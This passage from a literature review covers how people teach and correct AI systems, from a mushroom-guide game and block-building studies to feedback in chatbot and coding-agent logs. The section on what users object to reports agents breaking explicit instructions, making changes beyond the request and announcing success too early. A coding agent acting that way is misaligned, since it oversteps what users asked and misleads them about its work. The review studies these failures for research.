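### True descriptions and useful exaggerations

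Exaggerated descriptions can score higher under the formula, but participants almost always gave true ones. The simulated tourist chooses somewhat erratically and follows advice more reliably when the stated value is larger. If one of three mushrooms is spotted, the tourist takes it about 91% of the time after the true message "spotted is +1" and more than 99% of the time after the false message "spotted is +2". Over later patches, the tourist earns about 0.64 points per choice with the false message and 0.56 with the true one.

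People may have given up this small gain because they care about honesty. They may also not have realized there was a gain, because nobody told them that the tourists were erratic. A guide who expects tourists to take a spotted mushroom whenever spots are good has no reason to exaggerate the value of spots from +1 to +2.

Even a guide who knew about the gain would need to care very little about honesty to lie for it. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, score messages in this game as

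λ · helpfulness + (1 − λ) · honesty

where λ is the weight on helpfulness, and honesty is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Exaggerating about the spots gains about 0.08 points of helpfulness over later patches and loses 2 points of honesty. By this formula, only someone who put more than 96% of the weight on helpfulness would do it.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* that people make a graded trade-off when truth and usefulness conflict. Participants decided how willing they were to make a given statement rather than stay silent. For example, "red is +1" is false, because red is worth 0, but it can steer a tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. Liu and colleagues' plot of the human responses shows that, by default, people endorsed false statements more as they became more helpful.

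The menus in the horizon experiment usually included a true statement that was nearly as useful as the best false one. When teachers have such an option, a learner can assume that their descriptions are true. That assumption is less safe when the teacher has no similarly useful true statement to make.

### Inferring the horizon from the message

If people instruct for the present and describe for the future, the form of a message is a clue to how widely it applies. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that uses this clue. It relies on pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker meant from the choice to say this and not something else:

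P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here w is a possible set of feature values, u is the message and s is the patch in view. For each set of values and each horizon, the learner calculates how likely a helpful speaker would be to choose that message. It weights this likelihood by how plausible the values and the horizon were beforehand, then sums over the horizons. It infers from "take the spotted red one" that the speaker was probably thinking only of this patch, and from "spotted is +1" that the speaker was thinking further ahead and that spots are good in general.

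The researchers gave each participant's messages to several learners and calculated how well each learner would choose in an average later patch. A tourist who knew all the values would earn 1.75 points per choice.

| Learner | Points per later choice |
|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
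| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Learners that inferred the horizon did slightly better than learners that knew it, because participants did not follow the formula exactly. For instance, a participant who gave a description on a one-patch trip may have offered general information, which a learner certain of the short horizon would interpret too narrowly.

The pragmatic learner's improvement over the literal learner came entirely from instructions, whose average value rose by 0.42 points. The literal learner cannot use an instruction when the named mushroom is missing, whereas the pragmatic learner infers which features made that mushroom a good choice. Pragmatic inference lowered the value of descriptions by 0.07 points. The learner modeled speakers as exaggerating or understating when that was useful, so it discounted stated values that were almost always true.

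*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), an earlier version of the work, warns against assuming too long a horizon, because in its simulations a learner that did so overgeneralised and performed worse than a literal one. With the participants' messages, however, assuming a horizon of 4 worked better than a horizon of 1. The measure counts only later patches, which favours a learner that generalises broadly, so this result is weak evidence that the danger is small.

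### Requests in people's own words

The flight-booking game did not control the horizon, but it let customers write whatever they liked. Lin and colleagues use a similar weighting in their model of the customer, where a number α represents how much the speaker cares about the current booking rather than future ones. They call a request nearsighted if it does little more than identify a flight, and farsighted if it reveals a lot about the customer's taste. One farsighted customer wrote, "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!"

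Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for every message instead of estimating it from what people wrote, so their results can't show whether customers look further ahead when more bookings remain. They sorted requests into nearsighted and farsighted by checking whether their flight-only or their preference-only model learned more from each. "The cheaper the better" came out as nearsighted, although it reads like a general rule. The labels reflect how much a request helped each model, which may differ from what the customer had in mind.

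The rules also kept the effective horizon short. A correct guess by the assistant earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another description lost only 20. The assistant therefore had good reason to ask, and the customer could expect another chance to speak. A six-round game had about three messages, so each had to serve roughly two bookings. In the invented example above, an order and an explanation are almost equally useful at that horizon, which is consistent with the many requests that blend the two. But people may also blend them because one short phrase can both give an order and explain what matters.

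This blending is a problem for a learner that infers the horizon from the form of a message. For example, "i like the cheap jetblue flight" could mean that the customer likes JetBlue, or the name could just identify the flight. The mushroom menus removed this ambiguity. Lin and colleagues estimated how much the ambiguity reduces accuracy by using hindsight to select the better interpretation for a model in each round. That model was 62.9% accurate, compared with 59.1% for the model that always weighted both interpretations equally.

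The same corpus could provide a rough test of the horizon account. Six bookings remain at the start of a game and only one at the end, so customers should become more nearsighted as the game goes on. But customers who have already explained their taste have less left to explain, which would produce the same trend.

### Longer tasks and different listeners

No later study appears to have varied the horizon while letting people write freely, but two from 2026 are relevant to the account. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, asked 50 people to watch videos of 15 tasks and write what they would tell another person to do. The length of the 750 instructions grew much more slowly than the number of actions, from 9.1 words for a single action to 15.8 for three or more. On a scale where 1 means the writer spelled out every action separately, the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.21.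 People still tended to list actions that had nothing in common.

These writers had seen the whole task, so uncertainty about later decisions can't explain why they generalised. They may have wanted to save words. The same motive could have contributed to the shift in the mushroom game, where each tourist got only one message. If guides could have sent a ranked list of orders, they might have described less, even for a long trip.

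Xu and Wu's examples also include general orders, such as "put all the black objects in the bin". The mushroom menus had no general orders, such as "take anything green", so a guide who wanted to say something general had to choose a description. The experiment therefore can't separate a preference for explaining from a preference for messages that cover many cases.

People may also give detailed orders for very long tasks if they doubt that the learner can use an explanation. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals each specified a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI step-by-step instructions because they thought it was bad at inferring intent and setting priorities. One participant kept everything from the human version and added rules for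 the AI, including a daily check-in, so some of the orders supplemented the explanation rather than replacing it.

The participants did not run their specifications, so the study records what they believed an AI needed, based on the systems they had used. Their behaviour is still compatible with the formula, because a message's future utility depends on what the listener can do with it. In the invented example, if the explanation's future utility fell from 1.0 to 0.2, the order would be better at every horizon.

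## How does familiarity with the task and the machine change the wording?

The professionals who wrote step-by-step instructions for an AI system drew on their experience with such systems. Other kinds of familiarity can also change wording. After a month with a household robot, its owner may better understand what she wants from it, share enough knowledge with it to say just "the usual place", or have learned which instructions it can follow. Studies that vary any of these factors during teaching appear to be rare. Most of the evidence comes from people playing games together, ordering food or using coding agents, so it bears on teaching only indirectly.

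### What experienced players leave out

In *Modeling Expert Effects and Common Ground Using Questions Under Discussion*, Djalali, Clausen and colleagues (2011) analysed 324 games in which two people explored a maze and chatted by text. Each pair had to collect six consecutive cards of one suit, and each player could hold only three. The researchers ranked topics from level 1 (how the game works) to level 7 (whether the pair has already won), with choosing a suit at level 4, and noted the level of the first topic each player raised.

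They counted a player as an expert in every game after the first. Experts began 0.54 levels deeper than novices on average. One expert opened a game with "what suit are we looking for?", which assumes the partner already knows the rules. Most of the change seems to come from the first game, because in a separate analysis each additional game added only 0.02 levels.

Experience had a much larger effect on how much people wrote. Pairs of novices used 329 words per game, pairs of a novice and an expert 190, and pairs of experts 113. If players' word counts depended only on their own experience, mixed pairs would use 221 words, halfway between the other two. They used 31 fewer, so novices may also write less when their partner is experienced.

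Some of these differences could come from who kept playing rather than from experience with the game. Of the 102 players, 33 played only once, and those who found the game confusing may have been less likely to return. Comparing the same players' first and later games would avoid this problem, but Djalali and colleagues compare the groups as a whole.

Although experts skipped questions, they did not reliably finish the game in fewer moves, because many settled on a particular set of cards too early and then had to search for it. A teacher who knows a task well could make a similar mistake by starting at a level the learner hasn't reached. In one game that paired an expert with a novice, the expert explained the goal only after the novice had written "im so confused". A teacher might never give that explanation to a robot that shows no sign of confusion.

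These players were human partners with equal roles. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines expertise, meaning knowledge of the task at hand, in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for its user. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used that language can count as an expert by stating exactly which bookkeeping rules a program must enforce.

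A typical message from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up a five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that is 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures.

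The study suggests that an expert's message covers more work. According to the horizon account, that should favour explanations over orders, but the published figures don't separate the two. The study can't show that experts phrase their requests more precisely, because a language model rated people's expertise partly by how precisely they phrased their requests.

Task knowledge may also affect whether people keep giving feedback. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The agent could learn nothing more from these users once they left, though they may have needed its help most.

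### How a name replaces a list of steps

Two people who work together repeatedly can shorten their instructions even if neither learns anything new about the task. *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a new cook who at first has to be told how much butter to melt and how much flour to stir in, but later only needs to hear "make a roux".

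In the classic experiment on this, from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), a director had to get a partner to put 12 tangrams, abstract figures with no obvious names, into a particular order. They could talk freely but could not see each other's arrangements, and they repeated the task six times with the same figures. The director would propose a description, and the two would correct or expand it until both accepted it. Once a pair has agreed on a description, they can reuse a shorter version of it. Later studies of such games have consistently found that messages get shorter and use fewer different words.

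Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, measured what replaces the words that instructors drop as a task becomes familiar. In their online experiment, 49 pairs of people built scenes of two block towers. One person saw the scene and typed instructions, and the other placed the blocks but could not reply. The same three towers recurred across 12 scenes, which were grouped into four rounds. McCarthy and colleagues, who analysed what appear to be the same 49 pairs, estimate that instructors used about 11 fewer words per scene with each round.

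Early instructions listed blocks, such as "two blocks placed horizontally side by side". By the last round, people might call the same tower an "upside down U". References to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per scene, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1.

In the final round, instructors named an average of 1.1 of the two towers. Each tower had four blocks, so if they described the remaining 0.9 towers block by block, they would mention 3.6 blocks, which matches the published average. The same calculation for the first round gives 5.6 blocks, but instructors actually mentioned 7.3. So at first, they often seem to have given a tower's name as well as listing its blocks, as in a message that ended "to form a long looking C". Listing the blocks probably taught the partner what the name meant.

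Maeda and colleagues found the same order in a laboratory experiment where 20 pairs built towers from real blocks. Headsets passed on only the instructor's voice and hand movements. In the first round, instructors described the blocks and named the tower near the end. In later rounds, they named it early.

Instructors still spelled out whatever had changed. The towers kept their shapes but appeared in new positions and orientations, and by the last round half of the instructors were using both words and gestures to convey these changes. The shape mattered just as much, but instructors might convey it with only a single letter, such as "C". A reward learner that gave more weight to whatever a teacher dwelt on would therefore underrate what the teacher and learner had already agreed on.

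Shared knowledge also makes a recording harder for outsiders to use. The vocabularies of different online pairs grew further apart over the rounds because each pair settled on its own names. In the laboratory, eight of the 20 instructors came to show where blocks went with a gesture and a vague phrase like "this way", while four moved towards using words alone. A transcript of those eight would omit much of what they conveyed by gesture.

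### Why practice can also make instructions longer

Familiarity does not always shorten messages. *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) examines 795 games of CerealBar, in which a leader writes instructions to a follower and both collect sets of matching cards. People played with many different partners over four months, so any shared knowledge belonged mostly to the community of players, and it grew along with their skill at the game.

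Between the first and last tenth of the games, the average score rose from 3.8 to 12.3. Instructions grew by about 18%, from 11.9 to 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the number of different words also increased. Leaders had begun to combine several tasks in one message. For example, one message asked for a card and then added "turn around and go left and get the 1 green circle card". The number of cards per instruction rose by about 12%, so combining tasks accounts for roughly two thirds of the growth in length.

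Tokens per card rose from 9.9 to 11.8, then fell to 10.7. Effenberger and colleagues attribute the late fall to growing conventions, which would be the same process as in the tangram game. But leaders still used slightly more tokens per card at the end than at the beginning. The objects in CerealBar were familiar things like buildings and ice, so leaders had no long descriptions to shorten.

CerealBar differs from the other games mainly in that it rewards people for doing more. A pair building two towers gains nothing from a third, so when they need less effort, their messages get shorter. CerealBar leaders could use the effort they saved on another card. Similarly, the owner of a household robot might say less and less about where it should charge, but give longer instructions for the housework as she trusts it with more chores.

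### Short instructions without a shared history

People also compress instructions when they have no history with the listener. Xu and Wu's participants, students with no robotics experience, did so when they wrote instructions for longer tasks. Xu and Wu chose a human listener because they expected people to be more literal with a robot.

The researchers split every action into three components: the action itself, the object, and where it should end up. For example, moving three black objects into a bin has nine components. "Put all the black objects in the bin" mentions all nine, but the listener has to look at the scene to find out which three objects it means. Their published averages imply the following breakdown:

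| How the instruction conveyed each component | Tasks with one action | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Mentioned, but the listener has to work it out from the scene | 6% | 47% |
| Left out | 5% | 26% |

Xu and Wu call the first row "groundedness" and the first two rows together "coverage". Coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74, a much smaller drop than in groundedness, so people still mentioned most of the task but relied on the listener to work out what they meant.

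The size of a task differs from familiarity with it, and in this study size is also hard to separate from the task's structure. Only three of the 15 tasks required people to list separate actions, and all three involved just a banana and a Rubik's cube. Every task with three or more actions could be summed up by a rule or a purpose, such as sorting food by colour or clearing away toys. Long tasks with unrelated steps might have produced much more explicit instructions.

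Even so, these results mean that a short instruction is poor evidence of a shared history, because the writer may be relying on what anyone in the room could see. Machines handle some kinds of unstated information better than others. When Xu and Wu reworded the same tasks for the best of three robot-control systems, references that depended on the scene lowered its success rate by only 2.8 percentage points. Leaving the references out lowered it by 11.1 points, and stating only a purpose lowered it by 15.2.

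### Telling people what a robot can do

Someone who has never used a particular robot has to guess how to talk to it. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the robot can help by explaining itself. Their analysis covered 113 people who each visited a mock restaurant three times and ordered from a robot waiter. One version of the robot explained its abilities and limits in advance. A second explained what it had understood and expected, but only when it detected a problem, and a third just apologised.

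| Average words per utterance | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only apologises | 3.92 | 6.04 | 6.92 |
| Robot explains after problems | 3.89 | 6.94 | 7.51 |
| Robot explains in advance | 4.63 | 7.72 | 8.15 |

Direct requests for food, such as "Pizza", made up 15% of what people said when they heard the explanation in advance, compared with 20% when the robot only apologised. Statements that gave the robot information made up 14%, compared with 8%. One person who heard the explanation in advance told the robot about a friend's diet and asked what it could offer. In a teaching setting, this would be a move from instruction towards description. The professionals explained less when they doubted the AI.

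The effect may be smaller than it looks. Only three of the 37 people who got explanations in advance were completely unfamiliar with social robots, compared with 11 of the 40 who met the apologising robot. People may also have said more because the robot did. But 13 of the 36 people who got explanations after problems were completely unfamiliar with social robots, and this group also used more words than the apology group on the later visits. Inexperience alone doesn't explain why the apology group said less.

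Reimann and colleagues interpret the growth over the three visits as a sign that people use more words once they know the robot. This interpretation is much less certain, because the task changed after the first visit. On the later visits, people had to act out scenarios. One involved ordering for a vegan and a friend who could not eat gluten, which would take more words than "Pizza" whether or not the person knew the robot.

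Knowing the robot's limits may also change what people do when it fails. In some of the lowest-rated visits, the robot did not hear the customer. People warned about its limits repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while those with the apologising robot looked confused and waited. The researchers examined only five such visits per group. Still, the difference matters for a learner, because a confused user may offer no correction.

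### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Long-term experience with a machine is easier to study in usage logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. By default, the agent had to ask for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

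Anthropic suggests that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may interrupt more often without objecting more often. A new user can stop an unwanted action by refusing permission, but a user who has switched off permission requests has to interrupt. The figures don't show whether experienced users object more often, because they don't break down refusals by user experience or include pushback in ordinary messages.

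Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more input. The comparison also includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day, so they were probably unusual from the start.

A user's experience changes what a learner can infer from silence. New users have usually approved an agent's file edits, while experienced users may not have seen them. But approval is also weak evidence, because users grant 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Since auto mode is now the default on several plans, many new users no longer start by approving every action, so this comparison may not hold for them.

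Interruptions are more informative, but they aren't always criticism. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, at 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, people either had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. A learner that treated every interruption as a sign of a mistake would penalise some work that had given users what they needed.

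## What feedback do people give chatbots and coding agents in daily use?

Most people who correct a machine today are using it for an everyday task, such as getting a recipe from a chatbot or a bug fix from a coding agent. Logs of these conversations contain far more naturally occurring feedback than any teaching study. But researchers have to find it among messages that people wrote for other reasons, and the counts depend heavily on what they look for.

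### Counting feedback in chatbot conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues made an early count by hand. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in which the user had written more than once, and kept 223 after removing offensive ones and those not in English. The 101 cases of feedback in 77 of these conversations were mostly attempts to get a better answer:

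| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer lacked | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and adds information | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A second annotator went through 68 of the conversations. Where both annotators found feedback, they agreed on its kind 79% of the time.

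A language model then searched for feedback and did much worse. In the conversations that the researchers had labelled, it reported 134 cases, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 0.43. Its recall (the share of the real cases that it found) was 0.58. Some of the mistakes are debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this as a request for missing information, while the human annotator labelled it as a new question.

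Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same search on 334,319 longer conversations and found 173,859 cases of feedback. If the error rates stayed the same, about 75,000 of these are genuine and the search missed another 56,000, for a true total of about 131,000. The search found about 15 negative cases for every positive one, compared with 10 in the hand count.

People may be giving more feedback than they used to. A sample of 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot corpus contained only 11 cases of negative feedback, although annotators found 48 chatbot errors. The newer logs have about 41 negative cases per 100 usable conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally. People in the two corpora also had different reasons for chatting, so this is only a rough comparison.

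### Why feedback piles up late in a conversation

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. WildChat's logs come from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The study used Don-Yehiya and colleagues' feedback categories and reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

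| Position of the user's message | LMSYS: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These percentages are too high to serve as general rates. The LMSYS conversations were the ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but they were long, with more than five follow-up messages each on average.

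The rise towards the end is probably due in large part to which users remain. Users who get a good answer can leave, so those who write a fifth message are disproportionately people who have not yet got what they wanted.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in all of WildChat's longer conversations. Of all messages, 27.07% opened a conversation and 40.40% were new requests. Another 26.51% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, 4.77% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% were praise. If the last three groups count as feedback, about 45% of follow-up messages contain some, compared with 92% in the hand-labelled WildChat sample.

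Part of this gap comes from the longer conversations in the smaller sample. Jin and colleagues also found that 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn were further attempts with feedback. The rest of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Jin and colleagues count a substantially reworded request as new, whereas Liu and colleagues count rephrasing as feedback. Liu and colleagues also treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short, though someone else might call it the next step in making a plot.

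### Pushback against coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands over many steps, so users have more to object to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who chose to make their logs public. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. In the sessions with Claude Code, which make up about 69% of the collection, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

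Pushback here means one of three things. A correction is missing information or a new direction from the user ("you changed the wrong file"). A rejection is a refusal of the work that doesn't say what should replace it ("undo that"). A failure report is a statement that something doesn't work ("I get a 404 now"). Baumann and colleagues single out corrections and failure reports as frequent, which suggests that rejections are the rarest of the three. This would make sense, because a bare "no" does little to help the agent produce what the user wants.

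Two of the researchers labelled 90 prompts independently. Their kappa was 0.83 for the exact label and 0.89 for whether the prompt was pushback, which is high for this kind of work. The language model that labelled the full collection was less reliable. On 100 prompts, it matched the final human labels 67% of the time on the exact label and 79% on whether there was pushback. A larger model did somewhat better (74% and 83%), but it cost too much to run because every label requires reading the whole session up to that point.

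If all the mistakes went in the same direction, the true rate of pushback could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably much closer to 46%.

The definition of a correction is a bigger concern than the labels. It includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", where the agent has done nothing wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard on 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They counted only episodes in which a user's message showed that the agent had departed from what the user asked for or meant, and a second check removed almost half of the candidates.

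This left 16,118 episodes. Command-line tools such as Claude Code had about 5 episodes per 100 user messages, a ninth of the rate of pushback in SWE-chat. Assistants built into a code editor had about 13. One episode can take several messages, which explains some of the difference from SWE-chat. But much of the pushback counted in SWE-chat is probably ordinary steering by people who are working out what they want as they go.

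### What users object to

Users mostly object that the agent did something other than what they asked. In 38% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent broke an explicit instruction, for example by asking for confirmation after the user had told it not to. It misread the request in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% (often by announcing success too early), and wrote faulty code in 18%. An episode can belong to more than one group.

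Developers gave similar reasons for stepping in when surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those surveyed, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% cited wrong or overcomplicated approaches, and 51% cited changes beyond the request.

The figure for faulty code is low partly because it comes from chat logs. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer who spots a small mistake can fix it by hand in the editor without mentioning it in the chat. It is much harder to deal silently with an agent that keeps ignoring an instruction.

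Users who objected to a broken instruction had already said what they wanted, so a system that infers preferences from pushback should not count these objections as new evidence.

Users sometimes object to what an agent is about to do, like the teachers who spoke before the robotic dinosaur reached a building. In SWE-chat, the step in which Claude Code finishes a plan and prepares to carry it out makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

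### Fitting the logs to evaluation, instruction and description

None of these studies uses the three feedback forms from the collecting game, and their categories match the forms only loosely.

| Category in the logs | Closest form | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or thanks | Evaluation | Thanks may only be a way to say goodbye |
| Error pointed out, nothing added | Evaluation | Fits well |
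| Rejection | Evaluation | "Undo that" also names an action to take |
| Failure report | Evaluation | States a fact and leaves the judgement implied |
| Correction | Instruction | May state a fact or a new wish instead |
| Repeated or rephrased request | Instruction | Also implies that the last answer was poor |
| Request for something missing | None | May show dissatisfaction or only interest |
| Interruption | None | Need not contain any words |

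Of the 101 cases in the first hand count, 22 are closest to evaluations, 55 are closest to instructions and 24 are neither. In the collecting game, by contrast, evaluation was the most common form and instruction the least common. But a rephrased request also implies that the chatbot's answer was not good enough. If implied criticism counts as evaluation, nearly all 101 cases are evaluations. The comparison therefore depends on whether to count it, which can't be determined from the logs.

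The table has no row for description. Its categories classify a message by how it responds to the machine's last answer, so a general preference such as "I like short answers" would usually be counted as a correction, along with messages like "actually the API uses POST not GET", which state a fact about the software, not the user's taste. The logs may contain many descriptions, but these counts can't show how many.

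In *Programming by Chat* (2026), Tang, Xu and colleagues analysed 74,998 messages from developers to assistants in their code editors. They found that developers tend to report symptoms and machine output instead of diagnosing the fault. A pasted error message has no emotional tone, but it shows that the assistant's code has failed. A learner that looks only for positive and negative wording, as the one in the collecting game did, could easily miss this feedback.

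Many messages do several things at once, but few give more than one kind of feedback. Liu and colleagues found more than one kind in only 5 of 443 messages, including "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", and gave each of the five a single label. *Programming by Chat* allows several labels per message because many messages combine different acts. The two findings are compatible, because most of these combinations, such as supplying a file and asking for a change to it, involve at most one piece of feedback.

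### Why there is so little praise

Praise made up 9% of the feedback in the first hand count and 1.25% of all messages in WildChat. By contrast, about 70% of the messages that players sent to Sophie, the simulated cook, were positive, and "good job" was a typical remark in the collecting game. SWE-chat has no label for praise, so it can't be used to measure how often people praise coding agents. A prompt such as "good, also add unit tests" counts as non-pushback.

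The main reason is probably that chatbot users want a result and aren't trying to teach. Correcting a chatbot can produce a better answer within seconds, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues call thanking it "less practical". Someone who has just received a good recipe has no next round in which praise could help. In the collecting game, the learner had more rounds to play, so people could use "good job" to get it to carry on in the same way.

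Satisfied users also leave without writing anything, so the log doesn't record their satisfaction. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot one question each, and 70 of them like the answer. Of those 70, 60 close the window, 7 ask about something else and 3 say thank you. Of the 30 who are unhappy, 20 complain and 10 give up. The log then has nearly seven complaints for every thank-you, although most people were satisfied. The collecting game avoided this problem because its records contain a message for every round.

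Several findings fit this explanation. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, reports that thanks often come at the end of a successful exchange, so even this praise is partly a way of saying goodbye. Tang and colleagues could see that a problem had been resolved in only 9% of their episodes. In the rest, the log doesn't show whether the agent ever got it right, and the researchers note that people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

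Users can also show approval by making a new request. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which sorts developers' prompts by satisfaction, counts a smooth move to the next step as a sign that the user was satisfied. However, some users who move on will have given up.

A third possibility is that people are politer to other people, since the learners in the collecting game were human. But Sophie's players praised a program from the start. They were teaching it, which suggests that the user's purpose matters, but they could also communicate only through reward and punishment. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people the same chatbot and ask half to teach it and half to use it, which none of these studies did.

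Some users praise chatbots to get something from them. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users thanked a model for answering improper requests, and many in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised it to coax it into harmful tasks. The size of this effect is uncertain because they used an automatic detector to find the praise. In their test on fully labelled conversations, the detector was right about whether a message contained feedback only 41.6% of the time, while answering "yes" every time would have been right for about 83% of the messages. The examples still show that praise in these logs is not always a sign of good behaviour. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were the best written, so many of those users may just have been pleased with a good answer to a hard question.

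A few users try to teach the model. One person in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told ChatGPT that it was wrong and added, "when I ask the question again say the correct answer and why". Jin and colleagues expect this to become more common once people know that a model will learn from what they write.

### What a follow-up message can teach a model

Attempts to train models on this feedback have had mixed results, partly because users leave things unsaid. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with praise, training a small language model on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently liked. A human judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 77% of comparisons. But the original model had never been trained to hold a conversation. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred the model trained on praised chats to the original 78% of the time, and it preferred a version trained on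 random chats almost as often, at 75%. So the praise seems to have added little.

Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, either with or without seeing the criticism, and trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers. When the stronger model had seen the criticism, the smaller models scored higher in three of four comparisons on a test of 80 short questions, but lower in all four on a test with longer and more detailed requests. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow a fully specified request less closely.

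Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the fault lies in how researchers score the answers. They asked models to improve 1,000 real answers that users had complained about. The larger model addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when shown it and 70% when not. But when only the version written with the feedback fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred it just 34% of the time.

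The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these figures make it look. A language model judged whether each answer had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). The same check worked well (0.81) on answers into which the researchers had inserted a known error. On those answers, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, a smaller but much more trustworthy gain.

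The same study found that 47.9% of the complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The rest were personal. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The original recipe was fine for most people, and the remark doesn't show whether the user is vegan or is only cooking for a vegan guest that evening. A learner would have to decide how widely to apply the remark.

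Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting feedback into kinds. Their method takes an answer that the model has given and asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of it if it had already seen the user's next message:

score of a word = log [ P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

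In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?" and gets "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." When this reply is added to the model's input, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. Hypothetically, if the probability of "water" fell from 0.4 to 0.1, its score would be log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. Training then makes words with negative scores less likely and words with positive scores more likely.

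Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness. A smaller model gained more in helpfulness but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't need to classify messages as evaluations or instructions, but they assume that each message shows what the earlier answer should have been. If the user changes their mind, the method would penalise an answer that was right when the model gave it.

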